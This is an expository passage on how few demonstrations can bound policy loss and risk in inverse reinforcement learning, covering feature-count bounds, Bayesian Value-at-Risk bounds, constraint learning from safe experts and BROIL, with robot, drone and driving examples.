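The standard guarantee is useless for this policy because it only limits the loss to about 3,789, and no policy can lose more than 1,000. At each step, all 19 good states are equally likely but one demonstration shows only one of them, so the errors in the estimated frequencies add up to 1,895 over the trip. The usual argument limits the loss to twice that sum.

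The result assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities and that the expert always takes the right action. It also assumes that every wrong action in a good state leads to a bad state, from which there is no way back, and that the right action can lead from any good state to any other. The drone example violates the assumption about wrong actions, because red leads to the trees, where the expert often is too.

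Xu and colleagues also describe tasks in which matching does as badly as the worst-case rate allows. Suppose a robot starts in one of two unconnected states with equal probability and takes a single action. Ten demonstrations show four starts in the first state and six in the second. Always acting correctly gives a total mismatch of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. Acting wrongly on 20% of visits to the first state lowers the share of correct actions there to the observed 0.4, but the wrong actions add a mismatch of 0.1, so the total is still 0.2. Matching therefore cannot distinguish the two policies, although the second loses 0.1 in expected reward.

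A robot that lifts patients could make both kinds of mistake. Dropping the patient leads to a state that never appears in the nurses' demonstrations, so matching feature counts should strongly discourage it. Holding the patient slightly too tightly may involve the same states as a good lift, in which case a few demonstrations give much less protection.

### Faster rates and what they measure

*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) studies a method that builds a model of the environment from its own experience. The paper's bound uses the expert's actual variance instead of the worst-case spread in Hoeffding's inequality, so the number of demonstrations is proportional to that variance divided by ε², where ε is the tolerance. In the deterministic case, the number grows only as 1/ε, so halving the tolerance doubles it instead of quadrupling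 it. The bound does not grow with the length of the trip.

In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove a faster rate for a variable expert. They study the version with linear rewards and an entropy bonus, which is close to the maximum-entropy method. With n demonstrations, two measures of error fall as 1/n. One is the squared error in the reward weights, which gives more importance to directions that affect behaviour. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's and the learner's trajectory distributions, which measures how much the two distributions differ.

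Neither measure is policy loss, but Pinsker's inequality gives a general bound on the loss that scales with the square root of the divergence. If the divergence is 0.02, the loss is at most 10% of the range of possible trip rewards. Lowering that bound to 5% requires a divergence of 0.005, which takes four times as many demonstrations. The fast 1/n rate for the divergence therefore becomes a 1/√n rate for the loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that if the true reward is linear in the features, the loss can be bounded directly, without comparing whole trajectories.

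Their assumptions also limit the result's usefulness when demonstrations are few. The features must be bounded, and any change in the weights must change the behaviour. The delivery example fails the second condition because many pairs of costs fit the same trips. The analysis can still cover the part of the reward that behaviour reveals. The theorem also applies only above a minimum number of demonstrations. This minimum is higher when changing the weights in some direction has little effect on behaviour, and it contains an unspecified constant, so an engineer cannot calculate it for a particular robot.

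The expert does not have to fit the model exactly, but if it doesn't, part of the error remains however many demonstrations there are. For example, no finite weights exactly reproduce the behaviour of the delivery expert who always takes the detour.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also explain the problem in the drone example more generally by comparing matching with maximum likelihood, which looks for the reward that makes the expert's actions most probable in the states where the expert took them. The two methods agree if demonstrations are unlimited or outcomes are deterministic. Otherwise they differ by a term that measures the luck in the demonstrated transitions. For the drone, maximum likelihood would use only the ten green actions and ignore where each flight ended up. However, when outcomes are random, its search can stop at a solution that is only locally the best. It is an open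 question whether any practical algorithm can avoid both problems.

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves fast rates for adversarial imitation without requiring a deterministic expert. These rates come from adding a regularisation penalty to the usual objective, so they don't contradict the lower bounds that imply slower rates for ordinary imitation.

### Recent results from a single demonstration

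Feature matching has also become practical for tasks where nobody has listed the features. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) start from the same idea as Abbeel and Ng's projection version, which sets the reward weights to the difference between the expert's and the learner's counts. They adjust the policy slightly and then recompute the difference, instead of solving a complete reinforcement learning problem for each set of weights. A neural network estimates the successor features, which are the expected discounted feature totals from each state and action.

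Jain and colleagues tested successor feature matching on ten simulated control tasks, including tasks with walking, running and four-legged robots. Each learner got one demonstration of 1,000 steps. Successor feature matching used only the states, without the expert's actions, and scored 16% higher on average than its competitors. Behavior cloning did badly even though it had the actions. Jain and colleagues think this is because a cloned policy behaves unpredictably in states outside the demonstration.

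The simulated physics in these tasks is deterministic, which probably helps because chance then affects little in a trajectory beyond its starting position. Among the features tested, those trained to predict the next state worked best, while those from a random network did well on the four-legged robot and poorly on the others. Jain and colleagues expect that features which distinguish many kinds of behaviour can express the expert's reward, but they have no guarantee of this.

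Besides the one demonstration, the learner uses data from a million steps of practice for each policy, equivalent to a thousand full-length attempts at the task. The method still requires exploration, and a hospital could allow this much of it in a simulator but not with patients.

Other recent methods reduce the practice or move it into simulation, although they do not match feature counts. *ReGIL* (Zhang, Verdoja and colleagues, 2026) uses one demonstration as a memory that the robot consults throughout training to guide its exploration and construct rewards. After less than an hour of practice, a real robot succeeded in over 75% of attempts across three manipulation tasks with varying starting poses and target positions. *Scaling Single Human Demonstrations for Imitation Learning using Generative Foundational Models* (Heppert, Nguyen and Valada, 2026) transfers one human demonstration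 to a simulator, where a programmed expert can repeat the task any number of times. Across three tasks, training on this data raised the success rate by 26.6% on average over a recent baseline, and the resulting policy also ran on a real robot without further training. In both studies, the researchers could count the failures because they already knew how to recognize success.

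## Can feature counts bound the loss or the danger of a given policy?

The guarantees of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire apply only to policies that certain learning algorithms produce. But an engineer can compare the feature counts of any policy with the expert's. Brown and Niekum turn this comparison into a simple bound, which they use as the baseline for their own method.

### The largest difference in any feature

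Let d be the list of differences between the expert's feature expectations and those of the evaluation policy, d = μ_E − μ(π_eval). The loss relative to the expert is w·d. If the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, then

w·d ≤ |w₁||d₁| + |w₂||d₂| + … + |w_k||d_k| ≤ largest |d_i|

The middle expression is a weighted average of the sizes of the differences, so it can't exceed the largest difference, which is the worst-case feature-count bound. An imaginary opponent who picks the reward after seeing both policies can reach this bound exactly by putting all the weight on the feature with the largest difference, with whichever sign makes the robot lose. Abbeel and Ng's straight-line distance is also a valid bound, but it is never smaller. If eight counts each differ by 1, the distance is 2.83 and the worst-case bound is 1.

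Suppose the delivery expert always takes the detour, with discounted counts of (4.095, 0) for road and gravel, and an engineer wants the robot to take the short route, with counts of (1.9, 0.81). The differences are 2.195 and −0.81, so the bound is 2.195. The opponent's reward is 1 for every road cell and 0 for gravel. If the true weights are (−0.2, −0.8), the short route loses only 0.209, less than a tenth of the bound.

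Some of this looseness is avoidable. Suppose the map also has a longer loop of seven road cells to the same destination, with a road count of 5.217. The loop scores higher than the detour under the opponent's reward, so an expert who wanted to drive on road would have taken it. The detour therefore can't be optimal under any reward function that gives a positive reward for road. Among the reward functions that do make the detour optimal, the worst for the short route puts the whole penalty on gravel, which gives a loss of 0.81. The bound is still 2.195 because it is computed only from the two lists of counts, without the routes that the expert passed up.

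### What the bound assumes

Brown and Niekum point out that the bound guarantees a limit on policy loss only if the expert is optimal. A robot that copies an expert's mistakes exactly has a bound of zero but has the same policy loss as the expert.

The bound also requires the expert's exact feature counts, but a hospital can only estimate them from demonstrations. Suppose the delivery robot starts half of its trips at a depot where every route crosses two gravel cells, and the other half at a depot where it can avoid gravel. The expert avoids gravel wherever possible, so it crosses one gravel cell per trip on average. The evaluation policy always crosses two. With gravel as the only feature and no discounting, the policy loss is 1. A single demonstration from the first depot shows two gravel cells, the same as the evaluation policy's average, so the bound is 0. A demonstration from the second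 depot shows none, so the bound is 2.

Adding a margin for sampling error restores the guarantee. In Brown and Niekum's eight-feature grid, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 17/√m for m demonstrations. For nine demonstrations this is 5.7, more than half of the largest possible loss. No theorem supports the bound without the margin, even though it never exceeds 10 and looks informative from the first demonstration.

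The demonstrations must also be whole trajectories, because the feature counts are discounted totals from the start of the task. If a recording begins halfway through a lift, the counts omit the earlier steps and give full weight to a step that should have been discounted.

### How the bound did on random grids

In their main test, on 200 random grid worlds, Brown and Niekum evaluated the best policy for the most probable reward given the demonstrations. The worst-case feature-count bound was above the true loss in every world but was much looser than bounds computed from a posterior.

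This record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the policies were mostly good. An optimal policy has zero loss, so any nonnegative bound holds for it. Testing whether a bound is too low requires a policy with a large loss.

In a harder test, reported in an appendix, Brown and Niekum started from the optimal policy and changed its action to a wrong one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. With one demonstration and no changes to the policy, the feature-count bound held in every world, but its error was four times that of the loosest posterior-based bound. The loss was zero, so the entire bound was error, which came from comparing one trajectory from one starting cell with an average over nine starting cells. As more actions were changed, the bound began to fail in some worlds, as in the example with two depots. With nine demonstrations, one from each starting cell, accuracy stayed above 95%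 even for policies that were wrong in 64 cells.

### The safest driver ranks last

A bound can also help an engineer choose between policies. Brown and Niekum tested this with a simulated car that drives faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and has to change lanes to avoid hitting other cars. The reward has six features, one for each lane, one for each side of the road, and one for collisions. The discount factor is 0.9.

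The only demonstration was 100 steps of driving that changed lanes at random, avoided collisions and stayed on the road. Brown and Niekum compared this demonstration with three policies. "Right-safe" avoids collisions and prefers the right lane. "On-road" changes lanes at random and ignores other cars. "Nasty" stays on the road and tries to hit cars. The test had no true reward, so the intended ranking is the researchers' judgement of which driving is safer. The figures are averages over 20 repetitions.

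| Policy | Collisions | Intended rank | Worst-case feature-count bound | Rank by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | 0 | 1 | 5.51 | 3 |
| On-road | 13.65 | 2 | 1.93 | 1 |
| Nasty | 42.75 | 3 | 4.11 | 2 |

An engineer who picked the policy with the lowest feature-count bound would get the car that ignores traffic. A posterior-based bound computed from the same demonstration ranks the three policies as intended.

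Lane use explains most of the failure. The car is always in exactly one lane or on one side of the road, so those five counts add up to 10 for any policy. The demonstrator and the right-safe policy both had no collisions and stayed on the road, so their difference of 5.51 comes entirely from their choice of lanes. If the demonstrator spent a third of the discounted time in each lane, that difference means right-safe spent about 88% of its time in the right lane. The on-road policy wandered between lanes as the demonstrator did, so its lane counts were similar.

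Brown and Niekum explain the ranking by noting that the collision feature is active less often than the lane features. This explanation fits the on-road policy better than the nasty one. They give no unit for the collisions, but if the figures are per 100 steps, the on-road policy's 13.65 collisions add only about 1.4 to its discounted collision count, which is less than its bound of 1.93. The nasty policy's 42.75 collisions add about 4.3, close to its bound of 4.11, so that bound may well reflect the crashes. The nasty policy still ranks ahead of right-safe because the bound allows a lane preference to matter as much as a collision.

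The reward that gives right-safe its 5.51 has a penalty of 1 for every moment in the right lane and no penalty for crashing. A demonstrator with that reward would have avoided the right lane. The bound still allows this reward, just as it allowed a reward for driving on road in the delivery example.

All three bounds could be correct upper limits. Right-safe's true loss could be close to zero even with a bound of 5.51. The ranking goes wrong because the bounds overstate the loss by different amounts for different policies.

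Removing the lane features would produce the intended order, with bounds of about 0, 1.4 and 4.3. But the engineer would be assuming that the expert does not care about lanes, and the demonstrations were supposed to reveal what the expert cares about.

### What clean demonstrations show about rare events

The demonstrator in the driving test never crashed, but one clean drive is little evidence of a low crash rate. Suppose the demonstrator crashes on each trip with probability p, independently of other trips. The chance of nine clean trips is then (1 − p)⁹, which equals 5% when p is about 0.28. At 95% confidence, nine clean demonstrations are therefore compatible with a crash probability of up to about 28% per trip.

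| Demonstrations, all without a collision | Highest collision probability per trip still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Counting steps instead of trips doesn't tighten the bound. Nine trips of 100 steps give 900 steps without a collision. If the steps are independent, this limits the probability of a collision to 0.33% per step, which is again 28% over a 100-step trip.

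These figures describe the expert. An engineer can measure the robot's own collision rate in a simulator as often as necessary. But if the robot crashes on one trip in five, nine demonstrations without a crash are too few to establish that it crashes more often than the expert.

The calculation also requires a fair sample of the expert's trips, and experts often demonstrate only successes. Zhou and Li (2017) give an example in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*. An agent has to cross an 8×8 grid that contains unsafe cells, and 20% of its moves go in a random direction. The expert's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but all 10,000 demonstrations avoid those cells. An expert with that risk would practically never produce 10,000 safe trips in a row, so the sample must have left out the failures.

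From these demonstrations, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm learned a policy with an 82.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell. The algorithm learned that the goal was valuable, but it treated the unsafe cells like other low-reward cells. The features measured closeness to the four cells with the highest or lowest rewards, and none identified the unsafe region as unsafe.

Even a feature that marked the unsafe region might not have been enough to keep the car out of it. In their experiments, Zhou and Li set γ to 0.99 and accept a policy as matching the expert if its feature counts are within a distance of 10 of the expert's. Each step in an unsafe cell adds at most 1 to the count of such a feature, so a car could spend several steps there on every trip and still match.

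### Checking for the danger directly

Zhou and Li solve this problem by specifying the danger separately from the reward. The designer sets a limit, for example that the probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps must be at most 20%. A program called a model checker can then test any fixed policy against that limit. The policy and the transition probabilities give the chance of moving from each cell to any other in one step. The chance of reaching danger within t steps is the average, over the possible next cells and weighted by those chances, of the chance of reaching it within t − 1 steps.

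If a policy breaks the rule, another program lists trajectories into danger whose combined probability exceeds the limit. The learner uses their feature counts as a bad example. It then looks for reward weights under which the expert does much better than the policies found so far, as in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and the safe policies found so far do much better than the bad examples. After each unsafe policy, it puts more emphasis on separating the safe policies from the bad examples. It stops when it finds a safe policy close enough to the expert. If it never finds one, it returns the closest safe policy it has found.

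On the grid, this method learned a policy with a 19.0% risk under a 20% limit, and one with a 4.2% risk under a 5% limit. Zhou and Li also tested it on a standard task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The rule limits the chance that the pole tips too far while the cart is well off centre on the same side. The learner had 2,000 demonstrations, none of which broke the rule.

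| Policy | Risk of breaking the rule | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Plain apprenticeship learning | 49.1% | 165 |
| With a limit of 20% | 17.2% | 122 |
| With a limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| With a limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall, so the cart never moves far enough to break the rule. In a third task, a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Limiting the risk of speeding to 20% kept the car from ever reaching the top.

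Zhou and Li prove that the method always returns a policy that obeys the rule, if it starts from one that does. Such a policy is often easy to find; on the grid, for example, the agent can stay where it is. The guarantee is the same for one demonstration as for 10,000, because the safety comes from the rule and not from the feature counts. With few demonstrations, the agent does its job less well, and in the worst case the method returns the policy it started with.

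The designer has to specify what counts as danger, and the transition probabilities have to be right. For the pole and the hill, Zhou and Li built the model from sampled data, so the risks in the table are exact for that model but not necessarily for the simulated cart. If an outcome happens once in a thousand attempts, a sample of 300 attempts has about a 74% chance of missing it. The model can therefore miss rare events too, although attempts are much easier to collect in a simulator than from a nurse.

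### Mixtures of safe demonstrations

Feature counts can support a safety guarantee of their own, even if nobody can write the safety rule down. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023), each expert may have a different reward, but all of them keep within the same limits, such as a maximum expected discounted amount of tailgating. Each limit applies to a cost that is a weighted sum of the features. The robot isn't given the weights, the limits or the number of limits.

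Take one such cost, with weights c and limit L, and two safe experts with feature expectations μ₁ and μ₂. If a robot follows the first expert's policy on a share λ of its trips and the second expert's on the rest, its expected cost is

c·(λμ₁ + (1 − λ)μ₂) = λ(c·μ₁) + (1 − λ)(c·μ₂) ≤ λL + (1 − λ)L = L

The same argument applies to every other cost and any number of experts. Any policy whose feature expectations equal those of some mixture of the experts is therefore safe, even if the policy is not itself a mixture. For example, a robot whose road and gravel counts are halfway between those of the detour and the short route stays within every limit that both routes meet.

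This result doesn't require the experts to be optimal, and it avoids the failure in the driving test. Suppose three safe drivers never crash or leave the road, and each keeps to a different lane. Their mixtures include every way of dividing time between the three lanes, all with a collision count of zero. The method certifies the right-safe policy because it is one of these mixtures, but not the on-road or nasty policies, which have positive collision counts.

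Inferring a reward can lose this protection. Lindner and colleagues describe a task with two actions, each of which the expert may take at most half the time, so the only safe policy chooses them with equal probability. A reward that makes this policy optimal must give both actions the same reward. Taking the first action every time is then also optimal, but it breaks a limit. In their grid experiments, none of the methods based on inverse reinforcement learning learned safe policies, while the mixture method always did.

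The certified set cannot safely be any larger. For every policy outside it, Lindner and colleagues construct limits under which all the experts are safe and optimal but that policy is unsafe. Even a robot with the same road count as a mixture but less gravel is outside the set, because it would use a verge instead, which some unknown rule might forbid. A designer who knows that more of any feature can only raise the costs could add such a policy to the set, because its costs would be no higher than the mixture's.

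If the experts are optimal, demonstrations can also prove that some policies are unsafe. Suppose average speed is the only feature, and one driver averages 50 while another, with a different reward, averages 30. If each driver prefers their own speed to the other's, a policy that averages 60 must break a limit, because the first driver would otherwise have gone faster. Some policies can be neither certified as safe nor proved unsafe.

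The certified set is tiny when there are few demonstrations. With one expert, it is a single list of feature expectations, and with two, it is the line segment between their two lists. If eight features can vary independently, the set has no volume with fewer than nine experts. In a simulated driving task at a crossroads, the method needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the set was small, the program occasionally failed to find a policy inside it and switched to a fallback controller that stops before the crossroads.

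Nine experts also means nine policies, each with feature expectations that somebody has to estimate. Lindner and colleagues give a number of trajectories per policy that keeps every cost within ε of its limit, but their proof leaves out a square when it applies a standard inequality. With costs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives

trajectories per policy > ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)²)

where n is the number of costs, k is now the number of policies and δ is the probability of failure. For one cost, nine policies, γ = 0.9 and 95% confidence, keeping the excess below a tenth of the largest possible cost takes 260 trajectories per policy, or 2,340 in total. The printed formula gives 208 per policy with eight features, which is not far off. If γ is 0.99 and the excess is again a tenth of the largest possible cost, the printed formula falls to 21 and the corrected number is still 260.

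A stricter version allows no excess. It draws a region of uncertainty around each expert's counts and certifies a policy only if its counts would be a mixture of the experts' true counts wherever those lie in the regions. Lindner and colleagues note that the set of certified policies can be empty when the regions are large, especially with only one trajectory from each expert. They suggest assuming that outcomes are deterministic, or that every trajectory is safe.

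The assumption that the experts are safe is hard to check with few demonstrations because it concerns their average behaviour. If the limit is one collision in 100 trips, an expert who collides on 20 in 100 would still complete nine trips without a collision 13% of the time.

### Planning for the worst reward that fits

The worst-case feature-count bound assumes an optimal expert but allows rewards under which the expert would be far from optimal. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) excludes every reward under which the expert's value is more than ε below the best possible. To test a reward, its algorithm solves the task for that reward and compares the best value with the expert's. The algorithm then looks for the max-min policy, the one whose lowest value over all the remaining rewards is highest.

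In one example, there are two routes and two possible rewards. The top route is worth 100 under the first reward and 70 under the second, and the bottom route is worth 90 under both. The expert takes the top route. If ε is 25, both rewards are possible, because the expert loses nothing under the first and 20 under the second. Apprenticeship learning copies the expert and could end up with 70, while the max-min policy takes the bottom route and earns 90 under either reward.

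The advantage depends on ε, the largest mistake the designer allows the expert. Weighted averages of the two rewards are also possible, and a smaller ε excludes those closest to the second reward. For any ε up to 20, the top route is worth at least 90 − ε under the remaining rewards. If the expert is optimal (ε = 0), both routes guarantee 90.

The same set of rewards gives a tighter bound on policy loss. Under every reward in it, the best possible value is at most the expert's value plus ε, so

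policy loss ≤ ε + max over w in the set of w·(μ_E − μ(π_eval))

In the delivery example with the seven-cell loop and an optimal expert, this limit is 0.81 instead of 2.195. In the driving test, it would exclude the reward that only penalizes the right lane unless ε were at least about 3.3, roughly the demonstrator's loss under that reward.

Because the method works with rewards instead of matching counts, it can transfer to a new environment with the same features. Huang and colleagues computed an expert policy on a 10×10 grid with four kinds of terrain, then planned on a 50×50 grid with a fifth. The expert's behaviour doesn't constrain the fifth terrain's weight, so the worst-case reward gives that terrain the lowest weight allowed, and the max-min policy avoided it completely. In a balancing task with an unfamiliar coloured block on either side, a cart that had learned from one expert kept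 away from both blocks. After it also learned from a second expert that passed the yellow block, it moved over a wider range on that side.

The guarantee requires a reward that is linear in the features, a correct value for ε and the expert's exact feature expectations. For the grids, Huang and colleagues took the number of trajectories from Syed and Schapire's analysis, which requires thousands for accurate estimates. With fewer, sampling error can exclude the true reward from the set. A designer can increase ε to cover the error, but every increase adds more rewards to the set. In the eight-feature grid with one demonstration, Hoeffding's margin is wider than the range of possible losses, so it excludes no rewards. Huang and colleagues allow each weight to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and every cell in that grid has exactly one active feature. The worst reward is then −1 at every step whatever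 the robot does, so all policies have the same guaranteed value and the method cannot choose between them.

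## How does a posterior over rewards tighten the bound?

A worst-case bound has to hold for implausible rewards as well as plausible ones, so a single implausible reward can determine its value. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives every reward a probability that depends on how well it explains the expert's choices. Brown and Niekum use these probabilities to compute a bound on policy loss that covers all but the most damaging 5% of the posterior.

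### How one choice changes the probabilities

The posterior comes from Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

P(R) is the prior, the probability of the reward R before seeing the demonstrations D. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that an expert with that reward would have acted as the demonstrations show. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the products still need rescaling to make the total probability 1.

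The likelihood requires a model of how the expert chooses. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The model assumes that the expert takes action a with probability

exp(c Q*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(c Q*(s, b))

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in that state. This formula is called a softmax. The rationality parameter c describes how reliably the expert picks the better action. If c is 0, the expert acts at random, and as c grows, the best action becomes almost certain. The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of these probabilities over all the recorded pairs of a state and an action.

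Suppose the delivery expert can choose between three routes: a short one with 2 road cells and 1 gravel cell, a detour with 5 road cells, and a loop with 7 road cells. The expert takes the detour once. The table shows what four possible rewards imply if c is 10 and there is no discounting.

| Weights (road, gravel) | Value of detour, short route, loop | Probability of choosing the detour | Policy loss of the short route |
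|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 0, −1, 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| (−0.2, −0.8) | −1, −1.2, −1.4 | 0.87 | 0.2 |
| (−0.4, −0.6) | −2, −1.4, −2.8 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 5, 2, 7 | 0.000000002 | 5 |

If the robot takes the short route, the worst-case feature-count bound is 3, which comes from the reward in the last row. (The loss in that row is 5 because policy loss is measured against the best route, here the loop, not the expert's detour.) But an expert with that reward would almost never have taken the detour. With a uniform prior over weights whose absolute values sum to 1, this one trip gives a 95% probability that the short route loses at most about 1.25. With c = 100, this limit on the loss is about 0.95.

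### Evidence that feature counts leave out

The posterior gives a tighter bound because it depends on what the expert could have done instead. One choice between routes can rule out most of the rewards that the feature-count bound has to allow. A step with no alternatives multiplies the likelihood of every reward by the same factor, so it leaves the posterior unchanged.

Unlike feature counts, which require complete recordings, the posterior can also be computed from fragments of trajectories, or even isolated decisions, because each state-action pair contributes its own factor to the likelihood.

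Luck also matters less. Bajgar and colleagues point out that the probabilities of chance outcomes are the same under every reward, so they cancel when the posterior is rescaled. An unlucky run of outcomes, like the one in the drone example, is therefore not evidence about the reward. The program still needs the transition probabilities to compute Q*.

Brown and Niekum remove duplicate state-action pairs because they found that the likelihood can be sensitive to pairs that appear much more often than others. An exact repeat of an earlier demonstration therefore leaves their posterior unchanged, but it would count as a new demonstration in the sample-size formulas of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire.

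The prior can encode knowledge that the demonstrations lack. For instance, a hospital could assign zero probability to any reward under which dropping a patient is good. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior throughout and leave the effect of other priors to future work.

### Sampling from the posterior

With eight features, there are too many possible weight vectors to check them all. Ramachandran and Amir use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples possible rewards and visits the more probable ones more often. With a uniform prior, Brown and Niekum's version works as follows.

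1. Start from any weights whose absolute values sum to 1. Find the optimal policy for them and compute the likelihood of the demonstrations.
2. Propose new weights by shifting small amounts, such as 0.01, between pairs of features while keeping the sum at 1.
3. Find the optimal policy for the new weights and compute their likelihood.
4. If the new likelihood is higher, move to the new weights. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one, and otherwise stay.
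5. Record the current weights and return to step 2.

In the delivery example, a proposal to move from (−0.2, −0.8) to (0, −1) would succeed 58% of the time, while a proposal to move from the same point to (1, 0) would succeed about once in 400 million attempts.

Brown and Niekum run the chain for 10,000 steps. They discard the first 100, which still depend on the starting point, and keep every 20th of the rest, because neighbouring samples are very similar. This leaves 495 sampled rewards.

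### From samples to a bound

For each sampled reward R_i, the program computes the loss that the evaluation policy would have if R_i were the true reward:

Z_i = V*(R_i) − V(π_eval, R_i)

The first term is the value of the best policy for that reward. The second takes little computation because it is the sampled weights multiplied by the evaluation policy's feature expectations, which are the same for every sample.

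Sorting the 495 losses from smallest to largest gives an estimate of the Value at Risk. At level α = 0.95, this is the loss that the policy stays at or below with 95% posterior probability. The obvious estimate is the 471st value, since 95% of 495 is 470.25. But the samples are random, so that value could easily be too low. Brown and Niekum therefore go further up the list, to position

k = Nα + 1.645 × √(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up

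where N is the number of samples and 1.645 is the point that a standard normal variable stays below 95% of the time. For N = 495 and α = 0.95 this gives

470.25 + 1.645 × 4.85 − 0.5 = 477.7

so the bound is the 478th value, with 17 larger losses above it. For α = 0.99 it is the 494th, the second-largest loss in the sample.

The result is a 95% confidence bound on the 95% Value at Risk. The Value at Risk level, α, concerns uncertainty about the reward, which only more evidence about the expert can reduce. Running the program longer can reduce random sampling error, which is what the confidence level covers. With 100 times as many samples, the bound would be the 47,105th of 49,500 losses, which is almost exactly the 95% point.

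Brown and Niekum compare the evaluation policy with the best policy for each reward, so the expert does not have to be optimal. They also average the loss over all starting states, including those that no demonstration covers. If the demonstrations provide little information about some starting states, the best actions there will differ between sampled rewards, which can raise the bound.

### Results on the grids and the highway

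On Brown and Niekum's 200 random grid worlds, the bounds for the projection algorithm's policies were as follows.

| Level α | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9372 | 0.2532 | 0.1328 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 1.1428 | 0.2937 | 0.1535 | 1.00 |

These figures are bounds according to the table's caption, but average bound errors according to the text. The caption is probably right, because the figures for Syed and Schapire's guarantee in the same table shrink exactly in proportion to 1/√m, as expected of a bound but generally not of an average error.

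With one demonstration, the bound at α = 0.95 is below a tenth of the largest possible loss, whereas the formulas based on Hoeffding's inequality are vacuous even with nine. For scale, a single immediate step onto terrain that carries the entire penalty incurs a penalty of 1. The bound falls sevenfold between one and nine demonstrations, while a bound proportional to 1/√m would fall only threefold. It probably falls faster because the later demonstrations start from different cells and so show decisions in new parts of the grid.

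The bound at α = 0.95 was slightly cautious, with an accuracy of 0.98. The model of the expert matched the expert well in this test.

In the highway test, Brown and Niekum had no table of transition probabilities for the simulator, so they estimated the Q-values with Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that learns by trial and error. At α = 0.95, the bounds were 0.85 for the policy that drives safely in the right lane, 1.09 for the one that ignores other cars, and 2.44 for the one that tries to hit them. These bounds rank the policies in the intended order, unlike the worst-case feature-count bounds.

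Rewards that penalize collisions became more probable each time the demonstrator moved aside for a car ahead, while visits to the right lane made rewards that strongly penalize that lane less probable. But the gap between the first two policies is only 0.24, and the figures are averages over 20 repetitions with no measure of spread. An engineer with one demonstration might not get the same order every time.

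### Choosing a policy by its risk

An engineer who can compute a policy's risk can also search for a policy with lower risk. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a small grid of white and red cells with an exit in the centre. The robot sees one demonstration and then has to reach the exit from a different starting cell. The demonstration shows that red is worse than white, but not by how much.

Under the most likely reward, red cells are only slightly worse, and the best policy for that reward crosses them. Brown and Niekum start from this policy and try changing its action in one state at a time. They keep the change that lowers the 0.99 Value at Risk the most, and repeat until no single change helps. The final policy avoids the red cells because they are very bad under some of the sampled rewards. This search can miss improvements that require changing the actions in two states at once,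 and it must re-evaluate the risk for every change it tries.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, replace the search with an exact method called BROIL. It uses conditional Value at Risk (CVaR), here the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, because minimizing Value at Risk is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Value at Risk also does not measure the size of the losses beyond it. Suppose a policy loses nothing under 96 of 100 equally likely rewards and loses 10 under the other four. Its 95% Value at Risk is 0, but its CVaR is 8, the average of four losses of 10 and one of 0.

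BROIL looks for the policy that maximizes

λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (average performance in the worst cases)

where both averages are over the posterior and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the engineer chooses. For each sampled reward, performance is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. The whole problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

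A maintenance task shows the effect of λ. Leaving an ageing machine alone is usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces parts. With λ = 0, it always replaces them in the last of four stages of ageing and sometimes in the two stages before.

Performance can mean either the policy's own value or its lead over the demonstrator. To compute the lead, Brown and colleagues estimate the demonstrator's value under each sampled reward by multiplying the reward's weight vector by the empirical feature counts. This is the same comparison of feature counts as in the game between an apprentice and an imaginary opponent, except that the rewards are sampled from the posterior instead of chosen by the opponent.

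The choice between the two measures can determine whether the robot crosses red cells. Brown and colleagues test both on another grid of red and white cells with a single demonstration, using 2,000 sampled rewards and a level of 0.95. They set λ = 0, which makes both policies as cautious as the method allows. The policy that maximizes its worst-case lead over the demonstrator avoids red completely. The policy that maximizes its own worst-case value takes a short cut through a red cell, because white cells may carry a penalty too and the long way round crosses more of them. An engineer therefore has to decide whether to guard against doing worse than the demonstrator or against low value overall before asking for a safe policy.

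Brown and colleagues compare these policies with two that match feature counts. The maximum-entropy policy sometimes cuts through red cells and sometimes moves away from the exit. The other policy comes from a linear-programming version of the game, modified so that each weight can be positive or negative. The modified program minimizes the largest difference in feature counts, which is the worst-case feature-count bound. Its policy always avoids red cells, but it often takes random actions and does not always leave the grid quickly, because it is also optimized to match the demonstrator's total for white cells.

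BROIL beat both methods on average and worst-case performance, but the comparison favours BROIL in two ways. Brown and colleagues measured performance on the posterior that BROIL had optimized for, with no separate true reward. They also removed the assumption that the signs of the weights are known, and that assumption allows the game version to improve on the expert.

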